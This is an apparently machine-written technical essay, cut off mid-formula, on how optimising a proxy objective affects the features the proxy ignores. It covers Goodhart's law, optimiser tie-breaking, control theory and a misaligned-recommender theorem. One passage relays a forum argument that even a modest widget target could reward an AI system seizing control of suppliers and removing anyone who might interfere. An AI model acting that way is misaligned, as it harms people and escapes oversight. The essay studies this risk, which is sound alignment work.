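# Proxy objectives that depend on a projection of the input: what happens to the components left out

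## Objectives that see only part of their input

An objective function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and optimising means searching for an outcome whose number is as high as possible. Engineers, economists and managers write down what they want as a quantity and try to increase it, but the quantity usually covers less than they care about. Schools want education and measure test scores, governments want welfare and measure gross domestic product, and people who want to be healthy count their steps. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth starts from such cases and asks when maximising the simpler quantity leads to bad outcomes. Part of that question is what happens to the things the quantity leaves out. They may stay the same, drift, or fall to their lowest possible value, and only some of these results harm anyone.

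One of Neth's examples is a university department that wants good research and measures it by counting publications. At first the count and the research improve together. But staff time is limited, and eventually writing another paper takes time that would have gone into improving existing ones. The count doesn't depend on a paper's significance or originality. So even if nobody in the department wants bad research, it starts publishing many variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

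Economists call this kind of failure Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms. The question of what happens to the omitted features is more specific, because it concerns what state particular parts of the world end up in, and we can ask it even when no statistics are involved.

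### Measured and ignored components

A list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), describes a state of the world, with one number for each feature that matters to somebody, such as papers per year or the significance of a typical paper. The true utility u(x) ranks states as the people concerned would, over every feature they care about. Neth leaves open what sort of value this is (moral, aesthetic, prudential) and assumes that there is a correct way to trade the features off against each other, even if nobody can write it down. The proxy f(x) is the function that people or machines optimise instead.

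The feasible set contains the states that someone could bring about within the available resources and physical limits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020), whose model Neth adopts, describes this set with a cost function c and a lower bound bᵢ for each feature xᵢ. A state x is feasible if c(x) ≤ 0 and every xᵢ is at least bᵢ. For the department, c represents the staff's limited hours, and the number of papers published has a lower bound of zero.

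A projection P is a map that keeps some components of the input and discards the rest. Many proxies have the form

f(x) = g(Px),

where P comes first and g then turns whatever P has kept into a score. The measured component is the part of the input that the proxy depends on. The ignored component is the part that can change without changing the proxy. When P is linear, these are simply Px and x − Px. Applying a linear projection a second time changes nothing, so P(x − Px) = Px − Px = 0, and the two pieces add up to x again.

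Now take any change v that P discards, meaning that Pv = 0, and add it to the input:

f(x + v) = g(Px + Pv) = g(Px) = f(x).

The score stays the same however large v is, so inputs with the same Px get the same score, no matter how much they differ otherwise. Inputs with different Px can also get the same score, because g may map different values of Px to the same number.

Dropping features from a list is the special case in which P sets some coordinates to zero. If x₁ is the number of papers and x₂ their significance, the department's projection is P(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0), and g returns the first coordinate. A year with twelve papers of significance 8 and a year with twelve papers of significance 1 both score 12.

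P can also cut across the features at a slant. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are the papers of two research groups and that the head of department looks only at the total. The projection is then

P(x₁, x₂) = ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (x₁ + x₂)/2),

which sends both (10, 2) and (6, 6) to (6, 6). The ignored component is the imbalance between the groups. Both features appear in this objective, so somebody who checked the list for missing items would find none, and yet moving papers from one group to the other has no effect on the score. It also stops making sense here to sort the features themselves into measured and ignored ones, since a rise in x₁ alone shifts the total and the imbalance at once.

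In other cases, P is nonlinear and computes a list of attributes from a much richer input. Let x be the full text of a paper and let P(x) be its word count and its numbers of references and figures. Then x − P(x) has no meaning, because x is a text and P(x) is a list of three numbers. The ignored component is now whatever can vary among texts with the same three attributes, including whether the paper is correct.

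If P can be any function, every objective f has the form g(Px), because we can set P = f and let g be the identity. The notation is informative only when something other than f determines P, such as a measuring instrument, a form with a fixed number of boxes, or a list of features that a designer wrote down.

### Subset, tradeoff and correlated proxies

Proxies can differ from the true utility in several ways, and Neth separates three of them. With two features the formulas are short.

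| Kind of proxy | True utility | Proxy | Ignored component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ | x₂ |
| Tradeoff | αx₁ + βx₂ | x₁ + x₂ | the balance x₁ − x₂ |
| Correlated | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ |

A subset proxy, such as the publication count, depends on only some of the features in the true utility. Neth considers such proxies because people often can't measure every feature, so they include the ones they can measure and leave out the rest.

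A tradeoff proxy depends on every feature in the true utility but weighs them differently. (Neth describes the case without giving it a name.) The weights α and β say how much each feature matters, and someone who has no idea what they are may fall back on the plain sum. This looks like a different problem from omission, though in the linear case the two are close relatives. A little algebra gives

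αx₁ + βx₂ = ½(α + β)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(α − β)(x₁ − x₂).

The proxy depends on the sum x₁ + x₂ but not on the difference x₁ − x₂, the same slanted projection as in the case of the two research groups. If the weights α and β are equal, the true utility does not depend on the difference either, and the proxy ranks all states correctly. The further apart the weights are, the more the ignored difference matters. Results about omitted features do not automatically apply here, because reducing an omitted feature always frees resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, whereas shifting the balance between two features may free none. The consequences of a tradeoff proxy therefore need separate treatment in the discussion of harm.

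A correlated proxy measures a feature that people value only because it tends to accompany something that matters. For example, a funding agency that cares only about research quality might reward grant income, on the assumption that good researchers win grants. Everything the agency values is in the component that the proxy ignores, so the proxy works only while the two components stay correlated. Neth warns that such correlations are fragile and may vanish under hard optimisation.

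### Russell's remark and the three claims inside it

Stuart Russell (2014) made a much-quoted statement about ignored variables in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014) on Edge.org. He considered a system that optimises a function of n variables while its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system, he wrote, will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the solution "may be highly undesirable". He compared the result to the wish of King Midas.

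The remark combines three claims that need not all be true: that the objective leaves the other variables undetermined, that optimisation drives them to extreme values, and that these values are bad for the people concerned. The following sections test each claim separately.

The form g(Px) alone implies that the proxy does not determine the ignored component, but this is a weak claim. Suppose that happiness x₁ and beauty x₂ can each take any value from 0 to 4 independently, and that the proxy is x₁. Every state with x₁ = 4 is then optimal, whatever its beauty, so nothing in the problem favours an extreme value of x₂.

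An ignored feature is pushed to an extreme value only if something ties it to the measured one. Neth gives an example with the same two features, happiness (x₁) and beauty (x₂), and a shared budget, 2^(x₁) + 2^(x₂) ≤ 20, with neither feature allowed below zero. Happiness is now highest when beauty uses as little of the budget as possible, which happens only at x₂ = 0 and x₁ of about 4.25. Only the feasible set has changed from the previous example. Russell's word "unconstrained" is therefore a little misleading, since the push towards the extreme comes from a constraint that the two variables share. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a theorem that makes this version of Russell's remark exact for features that compete for resources.

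Outside that setting people dispute the claim about extremes. The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* grants it where the system maximises its measured variables or moves them to unusual values, and doubts that it is obvious otherwise. A factory system with the goal of as many widgets as possible gains from taking control of the whole world. A system with the goal of exactly 15 widgets might seem to have no such incentive, since ordinary efficient production already yields 15. The post then finds a gap in this reassurance. Let v be the number of widgets and let the objective be −(v − 15)². Its expected value is

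−var(v) − (E(v) − 15)²,

where E(v) is the average output and var(v) its variance, that is, how much output fluctuates around the average. Ordinary production takes care of the second term. The first term rewards making the fluctuations as small as possible, and in an uncertain world that can mean spare capacity, control over suppliers and the removal of anyone who might interfere. The modest target brings back an extreme one, in the variance. This is an argument about incentives and the post offers no experiment, but it does show that a moderate goal for the measured variable is no guarantee of moderation elsewhere.

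Another forum post, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, disputes Russell's claim, arguing that variables go to extremes only if the optimiser knows its environment perfectly. It argues that a capable agent unsure of the physics or of possible adversaries would avoid irreversible steps and gather information first. A commenter objected that Russell was making a straightforward claim from optimisation theory, and that the search for information might itself push things to extremes. The poster accepted the claim for textbook problems, where the optimiser can set the variables freely, but still doubted it for the real world, where some states are impossible to reach from others.

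Uncertainty alone does not seem to protect the features that the proxy ignores. Neth points out that each feature can be read as an expected value under some probability function, and that all the model's results still hold under that reading. The point about reachable states is harder to dismiss, because the theorem covers only processes that converge to the proxy's optimum, not those that get stuck or stop early.

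Concluding that an extreme outcome is harmful requires a separate premise. Neth sets out the argument: maximising the proxy brings all the omitted features to their minimum; it is bad if they are all at their minimum; therefore maximising the proxy is bad. The theorem proves only the first statement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express the same reservation about their result, which they say "may not even be suboptimal".

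In the budget example, suppose the true utility is x₁ + x₂. The state that maximises the proxy is then worth about 4.25. Optimising the proxy makes things worse if the world started at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but improves them if it started at (2, 2), which is worth 4, even though beauty falls to zero. The best feasible state, with both features at about 3.32, is worth about 6.64, so the proxy does badly by that standard from either starting point. Whether the loss of beauty counts as harm therefore depends on how much beauty is worth, how low it can go, and whether the outcome is compared with the status quo or with the best feasible state.

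## What an optimiser does with a component its objective ignores

Suppose that the ignored component, unlike beauty in the budget example, can take any value whatever the measured component is. A state is a pair (m, z), where m = Px is the measured component and z is the ignored one. Every m in some set M can occur with every z in some set Z. The proxy is g(m).

For any fixed m, the proxy score is then the same for every z. Let m* be a point of M at which g is highest. The state (m*, z) is optimal for every z in Z, and any state whose m does not maximise g scores lower, whatever its z. Choosing z at random doesn't change the expected score.

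This proof does not depend on how the optimum is found. But every search ends with a particular z, whose value is determined by the search procedure, its starting point, or a small penalty that the proxy's formula leaves out.

### Gradient steps

Gradient ascent repeatedly moves x a small step in the direction in which the score rises fastest, so that x becomes x + η∇f(x), where η is the step size. For a linear P the chain rule gives

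∇f(x) = Pᵀ∇g(Px),

where Pᵀ is the transpose of P. Now take a direction v that P discards. Its inner product with the gradient is v·Pᵀ∇g = (Pv)·∇g = 0, so every step is at right angles to v, and x never moves along v however long the search runs. If P is an orthogonal projection, as it was for the publication count and for the two research groups, x − Px keeps its starting value exactly. (For a skewed projection, x − Px can change, and what stays fixed is the perpendicular projection of x onto the discarded directions.)

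The objective f(x) = −(x₁ + 2x₂ − 5)² reaches its maximum of 0 everywhere on the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 5. Its gradient, −2(x₁ + 2x₂ − 5)·(1, 2), always points along (1, 2) or directly against it, so gradient ascent never changes the ignored component, which is 2x₁ − x₂ up to scale. From (0, 0), with a step size of 0.05, the search moves to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and converges to (1, 2) by halving the remaining distance at every step, while 2x₁ − x₂ stays at 0. A search from (4, 0) converges to (4.2, 0.4), and 2x₁ − x₂ stays at 8.

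*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the general form of this result for linear models with more weights than data points. Every gradient lies in the span of the data, so the search stays within its starting point plus that span and ends at the optimum closest to where it started. The argument also covers gradients computed from random subsets of the data, and momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) if the search starts at zero. It guarantees little about the quality of the solution, because an ignored component keeps its initial value, whether or not that value is good. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) notes that an arbitrary starting point leads to an arbitrary solution.

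The argument also needs P to be linear. Let x₁ and x₂ be the sides of a rectangle, and let a program raise the area x₁x₂ from 2 to 10 by very small gradient steps. The gradient of the area is (x₂, x₁), so the shorter side grows faster, and x₁² − x₂² stays constant. A 2 by 1 rectangle becomes about 3.41 by 2.93. The ratio of the sides drops from 2 to about 1.16, although a rectangle with any ratio of sides can have an area of 10.

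Many training algorithms also rescale the gradient coordinate by coordinate before each step. In the simplest version, sign descent (here ascent), each coordinate moves by the same fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) derives this rule from steepest descent by measuring a step's length by its largest coordinate. On the line problem, both coordinates rise equally from (0, 0), and the search ends within about a step of (1.67, 1.67). The ignored component 2x₁ − x₂ moves from 0 to about 1.67. It moves because rescaling turns the direction (1, 2) into (1, 1), which equals 0.6·(1, 2) + 0.2·(2, −1), and the second term lies along the ignored direction.

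Adam, a widely used algorithm for training neural networks, divides each coordinate's step by a running measure of that coordinate's recent gradients. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues prove a lemma about Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017). The lemma applies to fitting weights w to data X and targets y. If some multiple of sign(Xᵀy) solves Xw = y exactly, all three methods converge to it when they start from w = 0. In the line problem, X is the single row (1, 2) and y is 5, so sign(Xᵀy) is (1, 1) and the methods converge to (5/3, 5/3), the same point that sign steps reach.

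This movement affects only ignored components that combine several coordinates. If the proxy simply omits x₂, as a subset proxy does, the gradient in x₂ and the rescaled step are both zero, so x₂ doesn't change. This holds only if the gradient is exactly zero. With the objective x₁ + 0.001·x₂, plain gradient ascent moves x₂ a thousand times more slowly than x₁, but sign steps move both at the same speed, so a feature that barely affects the score can change as much as the one that dominates it.

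From (1, 1) on the line problem, plain gradient ascent ends at (1.4, 1.8). Multiplicative updates, which multiply each coordinate by a factor instead of adding to it, end at about (1.35, 1.82) when the steps are very small, because they keep the ratio x₂/x₁² fixed. These updates belong to a family called mirror descent, and Gunasekar and colleagues prove that every member of it ends at the optimum closest to the start, as measured by the distance built into the update (a Bregman divergence). No such rule holds for steepest descent under an arbitrary norm, where the end point can depend on the step size, and *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) still lists this as a difference between the two families. Some forms of momentum also break the rule for mirror descent. So a setting that an engineer adjusts only for speed may determine the value of a component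 that people care about.

The choice among tied optima can greatly affect accuracy on new data. Wilson and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which the first feature of each example is its label, the next two are always 1, and each remaining feature occurs in only one example. The adaptive methods end with weights of equal size on the first three features. On new data the two constant features together outweigh the informative one, so the classifier labels everything positive. Gradient descent fits the training data equally well and makes no errors on new data, unless negative examples outnumber positive ones by three to one or more. In their experiments with four neural-network tasks, adaptive methods also did worse on held-out data, even where their training loss was as low or lower. But neither way of breaking ties is better for every problem, since *On Generalization of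 Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) reports the reverse in other constructed cases, where gradient descent predicts only one class and adaptive methods predict the correct one.

### Random changes and selection

Evolutionary algorithms don't use gradients. A simple one keeps a current candidate, changes it at random, and adopts the changed version if it scores at least as well. If the random changes to the ignored component z are independent of those to m, they don't affect which versions the algorithm adopts. z then follows a random walk, which biologists call neutral drift.

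In a random walk the variances of the steps add up. With steps of typical size 0.1, the standard deviation after N accepted steps is 0.1·√N, or 10 after 10,000 steps. About a third of runs end more than 10 away from the start, and about one in twenty more than 20 away. The average over many runs is still the starting value. If z has bounds, say −1 and 1, the walk covers the whole interval within a few hundred steps, and afterwards a value near the edge is about as likely as one near the middle.

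Randomness produces this drift only if it acts on z directly. Adding random noise to x does this, but training on random subsets of the data does not, because each noisy gradient is still at right angles to the ignored directions.

When an objective ignores many components, a random choice of their values can look extreme or ordinary depending on how one measures it. A point drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions almost always lies close to the surface. Volume grows with the hundredth power of the radius, so the chance that the point lies within 0.9 of the centre is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. But the squares of the point's 100 coordinates add up to at most 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 0.1. The same is true of any weighted combination of the coordinates fixed in advance, if the weights form a vector of length 1.

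The result is slightly different for a cube, where each of 100 ignored features varies independently and uniformly from −1 to 1. The chance that all of them stay between −0.9 and 0.9 is again 0.9¹⁰⁰, so at least one feature is almost certain to be in the outer tenth of its range, and on average ten are. This makes it likely that some ignored feature takes an unusual value, but gives no reason to expect one from any particular feature.

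### Corners and centres in linear programming

Some algorithms do choose extreme values for an ignored component even when it doesn't compete with the proxy. A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. Its optimal states form a face of the feasible set, which may be a single corner, an edge or something larger. If happiness x₁ and beauty x₂ again range independently from 0 to 4, and x₁ is the proxy, the optimal face is the edge from (4, 0) to (4, 4).

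The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the feasible set. From (0, 0) it raises happiness to 4, finds no further improvement and returns (4, 0). If it started at (0, 4), it would return (4, 4). Interior-point methods, the main alternative, approach the optimum from inside the feasible set and add a penalty that grows without limit near each boundary. On the optimal edge this amounts to maximising log x₂ + log(4 − x₂), which is highest at x₂ = 2, so these methods return (4, 2). Rothberg (2025), in *Backing PDHG into a Corner*, states that interior-point methods always produce solutions in the centre of the optimal face.

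In practice, solvers usually return a corner solution. In a programme with m equations, a corner solution has at most m variables away from their bounds. A well-known test problem, pilot87, has about 5,000 variables and 2,000 constraints, so any corner solution puts at least about 3,000 variables at a bound, whether or not the objective depends on them. In *Concurrent Crossover for PDHG*, Rothberg (2025) calls such a solution the gold standard in linear programming because it is sparse, quick to write down and a good starting point when the problem changes slightly. Commercial solvers therefore follow an interior-point run with a step called crossover, which moves the answer to a corner. Rothberg, who works for the solver company Gurobi, reports that users rarely switch it off. For these solvers, Russell's phrase about extreme values is accurate even without any competition for resources,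 though a corner can give beauty either its lowest value or its highest.

The newer primal-dual hybrid gradient algorithm (PDHG) has no built-in tendency towards the centre or a corner. *A New Crossover Algorithm for LP Inspired by the Spiral Dynamic* (2024) describes PDHG's answers as usually much sparser than interior-point answers, because the algorithm clips variables at their bounds. But Rothberg found that moving a PDHG answer to a corner typically takes as many steps as moving an interior-point answer.

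Rothberg also tried to steer PDHG towards a corner, on 63 problems with large optimal faces. After the ordinary solve, a second run fixed whatever the original objective depended on and optimised a random objective over the rest. The original objective had left these remaining variables open, and the random one moved most of them to their bounds. In the 54 cases that finished within an hour, the number of steps needed to reach a corner fell to about 0.5 per cent of its previous level. However, the second run typically took about four times as many iterations as the first.

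Biologists meet the same problem when they model a cell's metabolism as a linear programme whose variables are reaction rates and whose objective is often growth. Kenefake, Armingol and colleagues (2022), in *An improved algorithm for flux variability analysis*, note that the optimum is typically not unique. They study a remedy that computes, for each reaction, the lowest and highest rate compatible with a score at or near the optimum. Some of these ranges are enormous because reactions can form a closed loop in which they cancel out, so any amount of flow around the loop leaves everything else unchanged. *Development of a Chlamydomonas reinhardtii metabolic network dynamic model*, which models a green alga, identifies such loops by searching for reactions whose permitted rates run to the model's limits of −1,000 and 1,000. A flow that large violates thermodynamics, and its size reflects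 only the limit in the model. A solver may return that flow, zero, or anything between, since all are permitted.

### Small costs that break the tie

*A proof for loop-law constraints in stoichiometric metabolic networks* describes one way to remove these loops, which is to minimise the total flow through the network. Circulation that achieves nothing then incurs a penalty, so the optimal amount of it is zero. The penalty can be arbitrarily small, because the original objective does not reward this circulation.

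Weight decay does the same for gradient methods. It subtracts λ(x₁² + x₂²) from the objective, for some small positive λ, which pulls every coordinate towards zero. In the line problem with λ = 0.01, the search from (4, 0) first moves quickly to near (4.2, 0.4), as before. It then moves slowly along the line, because each step multiplies the ignored component by 1 − 2ηλ, which is 0.999 for a step size of 0.05. After 5,000 steps 2x₁ − x₂ has fallen from 8 to about 0.05, and the search is close to its final position, (0.998, 1.996). The penalty completely determines the ignored component, while changing the final value of the measured quantity x₁ + 2x₂ only from 5 to 4.99.

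The size of λ mainly affects how long this takes. With λ = 0.00001, the same shrinkage would need about five million steps, and a search that stopped after a thousand would end almost where it would have without the penalty. Whether a small penalty determines the ignored component in a real system therefore depends on how long the system runs as well as on the formula.

The form of the penalty determines the value the optimiser gives the ignored component. On the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 5, a tiny penalty on the sum of squares selects (1, 2). A tiny penalty on |x₁| + |x₂| selects (0, 2.5), because a unit of x₂ adds twice as much to the score as a unit of x₁. In the happiness and beauty example, a constant penalty of 0.001 per unit of beauty reduces beauty to 0, and a bonus of 0.001 per unit raises it to 4. So even a tiny linear penalty drives a free variable to a bound, whereas a squared one usually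 leaves it at a moderate value. Competition for resources, which the next section covers, acts like a penalty that is part of the feasible set.

### Systems that change by themselves

In all these cases z changes only when the algorithm changes it. Populations, prices and temperatures change even if nobody acts on them, so the fact that an objective ignores them gives no reason to expect them to stay fixed. The standard model for such problems is linear-quadratic control. The state is a list of numbers x, and at each step a controller picks an action a. The next state is a linear function of x and a, and the controller minimises a sum of squares over time.

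Consider two variables that share one action:

x₁′ = x₁ + a and x₂′ = 1.1·x₂ + a,

where the prime marks the value at the next step. The cost is the sum of x₁² over all steps, and the system starts at (1, 0). The initial state already costs 1, which no action can avoid. The action a = −1 then brings x₁ to 0, and a = 0 keeps it there for ever, so the cheapest policy costs 1 in all. But the same action has pushed x₂ from 0 to −1, and from then on x₂ grows by 10 per cent a step. After 50 steps it is −1.1⁴⁹, or about −107, and after 100 steps about −12,500.

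A large x₂ does not lower the objective. It results from a single disturbance and x₂'s own tendency to grow. Even a separate action that could control x₂ without penalty would not make x₂ safe, because the objective would be the same whether the policy steered x₂ back to zero or left it alone. If the policy leaves it alone, an initial deviation of 0.01 grows to 1.17 after 50 steps.

Control theorists use the term zero dynamics for the motion that remains when the actions hold the measured output at exactly zero. In this example, holding x₁ at zero requires a = 0, so the zero dynamics are x₂′ = 1.1·x₂, which are unstable. With the same objective and policy, changing the system's factor from 1.1 to 0.9 would leave x₂ at about −0.006 after 50 steps, and changing it to 1 would keep x₂ at −1.

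The zero dynamics can be unstable even in a system that comes to rest by itself. Let

x₁′ = x₂ + a and x₂′ = 0.5·x₂ − a,

with the same cost and a start at (0, 1). Without any action x₂ halves at every step, x₁ dies out along with it, and the total cost is 4/3. The cheapest policy does better by the proxy. It sets a = −x₂ every time, which keeps x₁ at exactly zero and costs nothing, but x₂ now obeys x₂′ = 1.5·x₂ and exceeds 3,300 after 20 steps. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* derived the danger of a modest target from uncertainty about the world. This system contains no uncertainty, and holding one variable at an unremarkable value is enough.

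Adding a penalty r·a² to the objective at each step, with any positive r, would help here. Doing nothing still gives a total of 4/3, so the optimal policy's total is at most 4/3, and the sums of x₁² and a² over all time are both finite. Therefore x₁ and a must both shrink to zero, and x₂ must too, because x₂ = x₁′ − a.

Detectability is the general condition behind this argument. A system is detectable if, with the action at zero, every motion that does not affect the measured output dies out by itself. One can test this by checking that the output is affected by every eigenvector (a pattern the system multiplies by a fixed factor at each step) whose factor has size 1 or more. A standard theorem covers objectives that penalise every nonzero action: if the system is detectable and some policy can bring it to rest, the optimal policy brings it to rest, including the variables the objective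 leaves out.

The example with the factor 1.1 fails this test, because x₂ can grow on its own without affecting x₁. Penalising the action doesn't help. The optimal policy then corrects x₁ gradually instead of at once, but every correction pushes x₂ in the same direction, and x₂ still grows without bound. Including x₂ itself in the objective, as x₁² + q·x₂² with some positive weight q, does help.

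Any positive q is enough because at least one policy has a finite total. The actions 10 and then −11 take the system from (1, 0) to (11, 10) and then to (0, 0), where it stays, for a total of 1 + 121 + 100q. The optimal policy's total is no larger, so under it q times the sum of x₂² is finite, which is possible only if x₂ shrinks to zero. If x₂ grew by 10 per cent a step, the total would be infinite, however small q is.

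The minimum cost of keeping x₂ bounded can be calculated exactly. Let d = x₂ − x₁. The action cancels, leaving d′ = 1.1·d + 0.1·x₁, and d is −1 after the first step whatever the controller does. For d to stay bounded, the later values of x₁, each divided by 1.1 to the power of its time step, must add up to 10. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squares of these x₁ values then sum to at least 21, and the initial state adds 1. The controller can attain this minimum of 22 by letting x₁ rise to about 1.91 and then fall by a factor of 1.1 at each step, during which x₂ never exceeds 0.91. The best policy therefore has a cost of 1 when q = 0, but at least 22 for any positive q, and only slightly more than 22 when q is small. In the static problems, a small penalty settled the ignored component with little effect on the original objective, but here the measured variable has to get worse before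 it improves.

All of this assumes that the sum runs for ever. If the controller counts only the first 50 steps and q is one millionth, letting x₂ grow adds less than 0.07 to the sum, while preventing the growth would add 21, so the optimal policy again leaves x₂ beyond −100. At this weight, controlling x₂ becomes optimal only when the controller counts roughly 80 steps. Discounting the future heavily has a similar effect, because a penalty that grows by 21 per cent a step has a finite total if each step counts for less than about 83 per cent of the one before. A small weight on a neglected variable is therefore a reliable safeguard only if the objective extends far enough ahead that letting the variable grow would add more to the sum than controlling it.

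## How competition for resources drives ignored components down

Beauty fell to zero in the budget example because it shared a limited resource with happiness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave general conditions for this result in 2020.

### The theorem and its assumptions

In their model, a robot changes the world on a person's behalf. The world has L features, and the true utility u(x) rises whenever any of them rises. The person gives the robot a subset proxy f that depends on only J < L of the features and is continuous and strictly increasing in each of those J. As before, a state x is feasible if c(x) ≤ 0 and every xᵢ is at least bᵢ. The theorem also requires the cost function c to be continuous and strictly increasing in every feature, so that increasing any feature uses up some of the shared resource.

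The robot moves continuously through feasible states. The model does not specify the robot's algorithm and requires only that the proxy score eventually approaches the highest attainable value, or grows without limit if there is no highest value. By Theorem 1, if the robot's path converges to a state x*, every ignored feature in x* is at its lower bound.

Suppose, for contradiction, that some ignored feature xₖ is still above bₖ in x*. Lowering it by a small amount ε, without going below bₖ, brings the cost strictly below 0, because c is strictly increasing in xₖ. Because c is continuous, we can then raise some measured feature xⱼ by a small amount δ and keep the cost at or below 0, so the new state x′ is feasible. The proxy f does not depend on xₖ and is strictly increasing in xⱼ, so f(x′) > f(x*). Because f is continuous, the score along the robot's path approaches f(x*), which is less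 than f(x′). This contradicts the requirement that the score approach the highest attainable value.

The proof doesn't use the true utility, so the theorem holds regardless of how much people value the ignored features. It also holds however little the proxy gains by sacrificing them. In the budget example, where 2^(x₁) + 2^(x₂) could be at most 20, reducing beauty from 1 to 0 raises happiness only from about 4.17 to 4.25, but an optimiser that fully maximises happiness still makes the trade.

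But an optimiser that stops within 0.1 of the highest attainable happiness may leave beauty anywhere between 0 and about 1.18. A proxy with a target for happiness can also leave beauty free to vary. If the target is exactly 2, reaching it takes 4 of the 20 units, and beauty can have any value from 0 to 4.

The assumption that cost is continuous rules out resources that can only be added in large amounts. Suppose a bakery's proxy counts loaves and ignores the shop's cleanliness. Its oven can bake 100 loaves a day, and a second oven would cost more than the whole cleaning budget. Once the bakery makes 100 loaves, cutting the cleaning budget can't produce another one, so the proxy gives no reason to cut it. The assumption that cost increases in every feature fails if neglecting a feature uses more resources than looking after it, for example when unmaintained machines break down and take more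 labour than maintenance would have. The discussion of ignored components that follow the measured ones covers such links between features.

The robot's path may also never settle on one state. If it keeps moving among equally good states in a bounded feasible set, the proof still applies to every state it keeps returning to, and the ignored features are at their bounds there too. Paths on which some features grow or fall without limit require Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, which deals with lost utility.

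### A recommender with four features

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of these four features. To represent users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen, they require the squares of the four features to sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

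Suppose every lower bound is zero and a chronological ranking starts the system at (2, 2, 6, 7), with the features in the order above. This state uses 93 of the 100 units and has a utility of 17. If the proxy is the sum of the first two features, it is highest at about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where the true utility is about 14.1. The best feasible state is (5, 5, 5, 5), with a utility of 20.

The true utility rises before it falls. Suppose the system increases revenue and engagement together, first with the 7 spare units and then by shrinking diversity and well-being in proportion. When the spare units run out, revenue and engagement are both about 2.74 and utility is about 18.5. Utility peaks at about 19.97, when each is close to 5, and falls back to 17, the chronological ranking's utility, when each reaches about 6.88. The system therefore does worse than the chronological ranking only in about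 the last 4 per cent of the increase in the proxy.

This pattern comes from the squares in the constraint. Lowering well-being from 7 to 6.9 frees 1.39 units, enough to raise revenue from 2.74 to about 2.98. Near the end, lowering well-being from 1 to 0.9 frees only 0.19 units, which would raise revenue from 7 to about 7.01. Both trades raise the proxy, but only the first is a net benefit, because the second loses far more well-being than it gains in revenue.

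In their simulation, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever two features the proxy covers. When every feature has a lower bound of zero and the proxy is the sum of its two features, those two end at about 7.07 each and the others at zero, so the final utility is 14.1 for any pair.

The example fits the theorem only because of these lower bounds. A sum of squares increases with a feature only while that feature is non-negative. If diversity could fall to −5, moving it below zero would use up resources again, so the proxy's optimum would leave it at 0 rather than at its bound. The exponential budget for happiness and beauty doesn't have this problem, since 2^(x₂) increases everywhere. If beauty could fall to −10 under that budget, complete optimisation would lower it to −10 to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32.

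### Workers with several tasks

People whose employers measure part of their work rarely abandon the rest completely, although *Consequences of Misaligned AI* predicts total neglect. Economists had studied this partial neglect long before 2020, in the theory of principals and agents. A principal, such as an employer, wants something done, and an agent does it in return for a reward that depends on imperfect measures of the work. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model within this theory and points to the distinction its multi-task branch makes between substitutes and complements. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes further effort on the other easier.

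The standard model comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression.

Let e₁ be a teacher's effort on basic skills and e₂ the effort on higher-order thinking. The school benefits by B(e₁, e₂) and the teacher bears a personal cost C(e₁, e₂). The test measures e₁ with random error of variance σ², and nothing measures e₂. The wage is a fixed sum plus α₁ times the test result. The bonus rate that maximises the joint benefit to school and teacher is

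α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)),

if the teacher puts some effort into both tasks. Here r is the teacher's aversion to risk, B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of one more unit of each effort, and C₁₁, C₁₂ and C₂₂ are second derivatives of the cost.

The numerator is the school's net gain from another unit of e₁. Since e₂ earns no bonus, the teacher raises it only until its marginal personal cost, C₂, reaches zero. Another unit of e₁ changes C₂ by C₁₂, and the teacher brings it back to zero by changing e₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂. If the tasks are substitutes, C₁₂ is positive, so e₂ falls, and the school must subtract the resulting loss from the gain in basic skills. The denominator accounts for risk. A bonus on a noisy test makes income uncertain, and a risk-averse teacher needs compensation for that, so the best bonus is smaller when the test is less reliable.

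Take the cost

C = ½e₁² + ½e₂² + ½e₁e₂ − 6e₁ − 6e₂,

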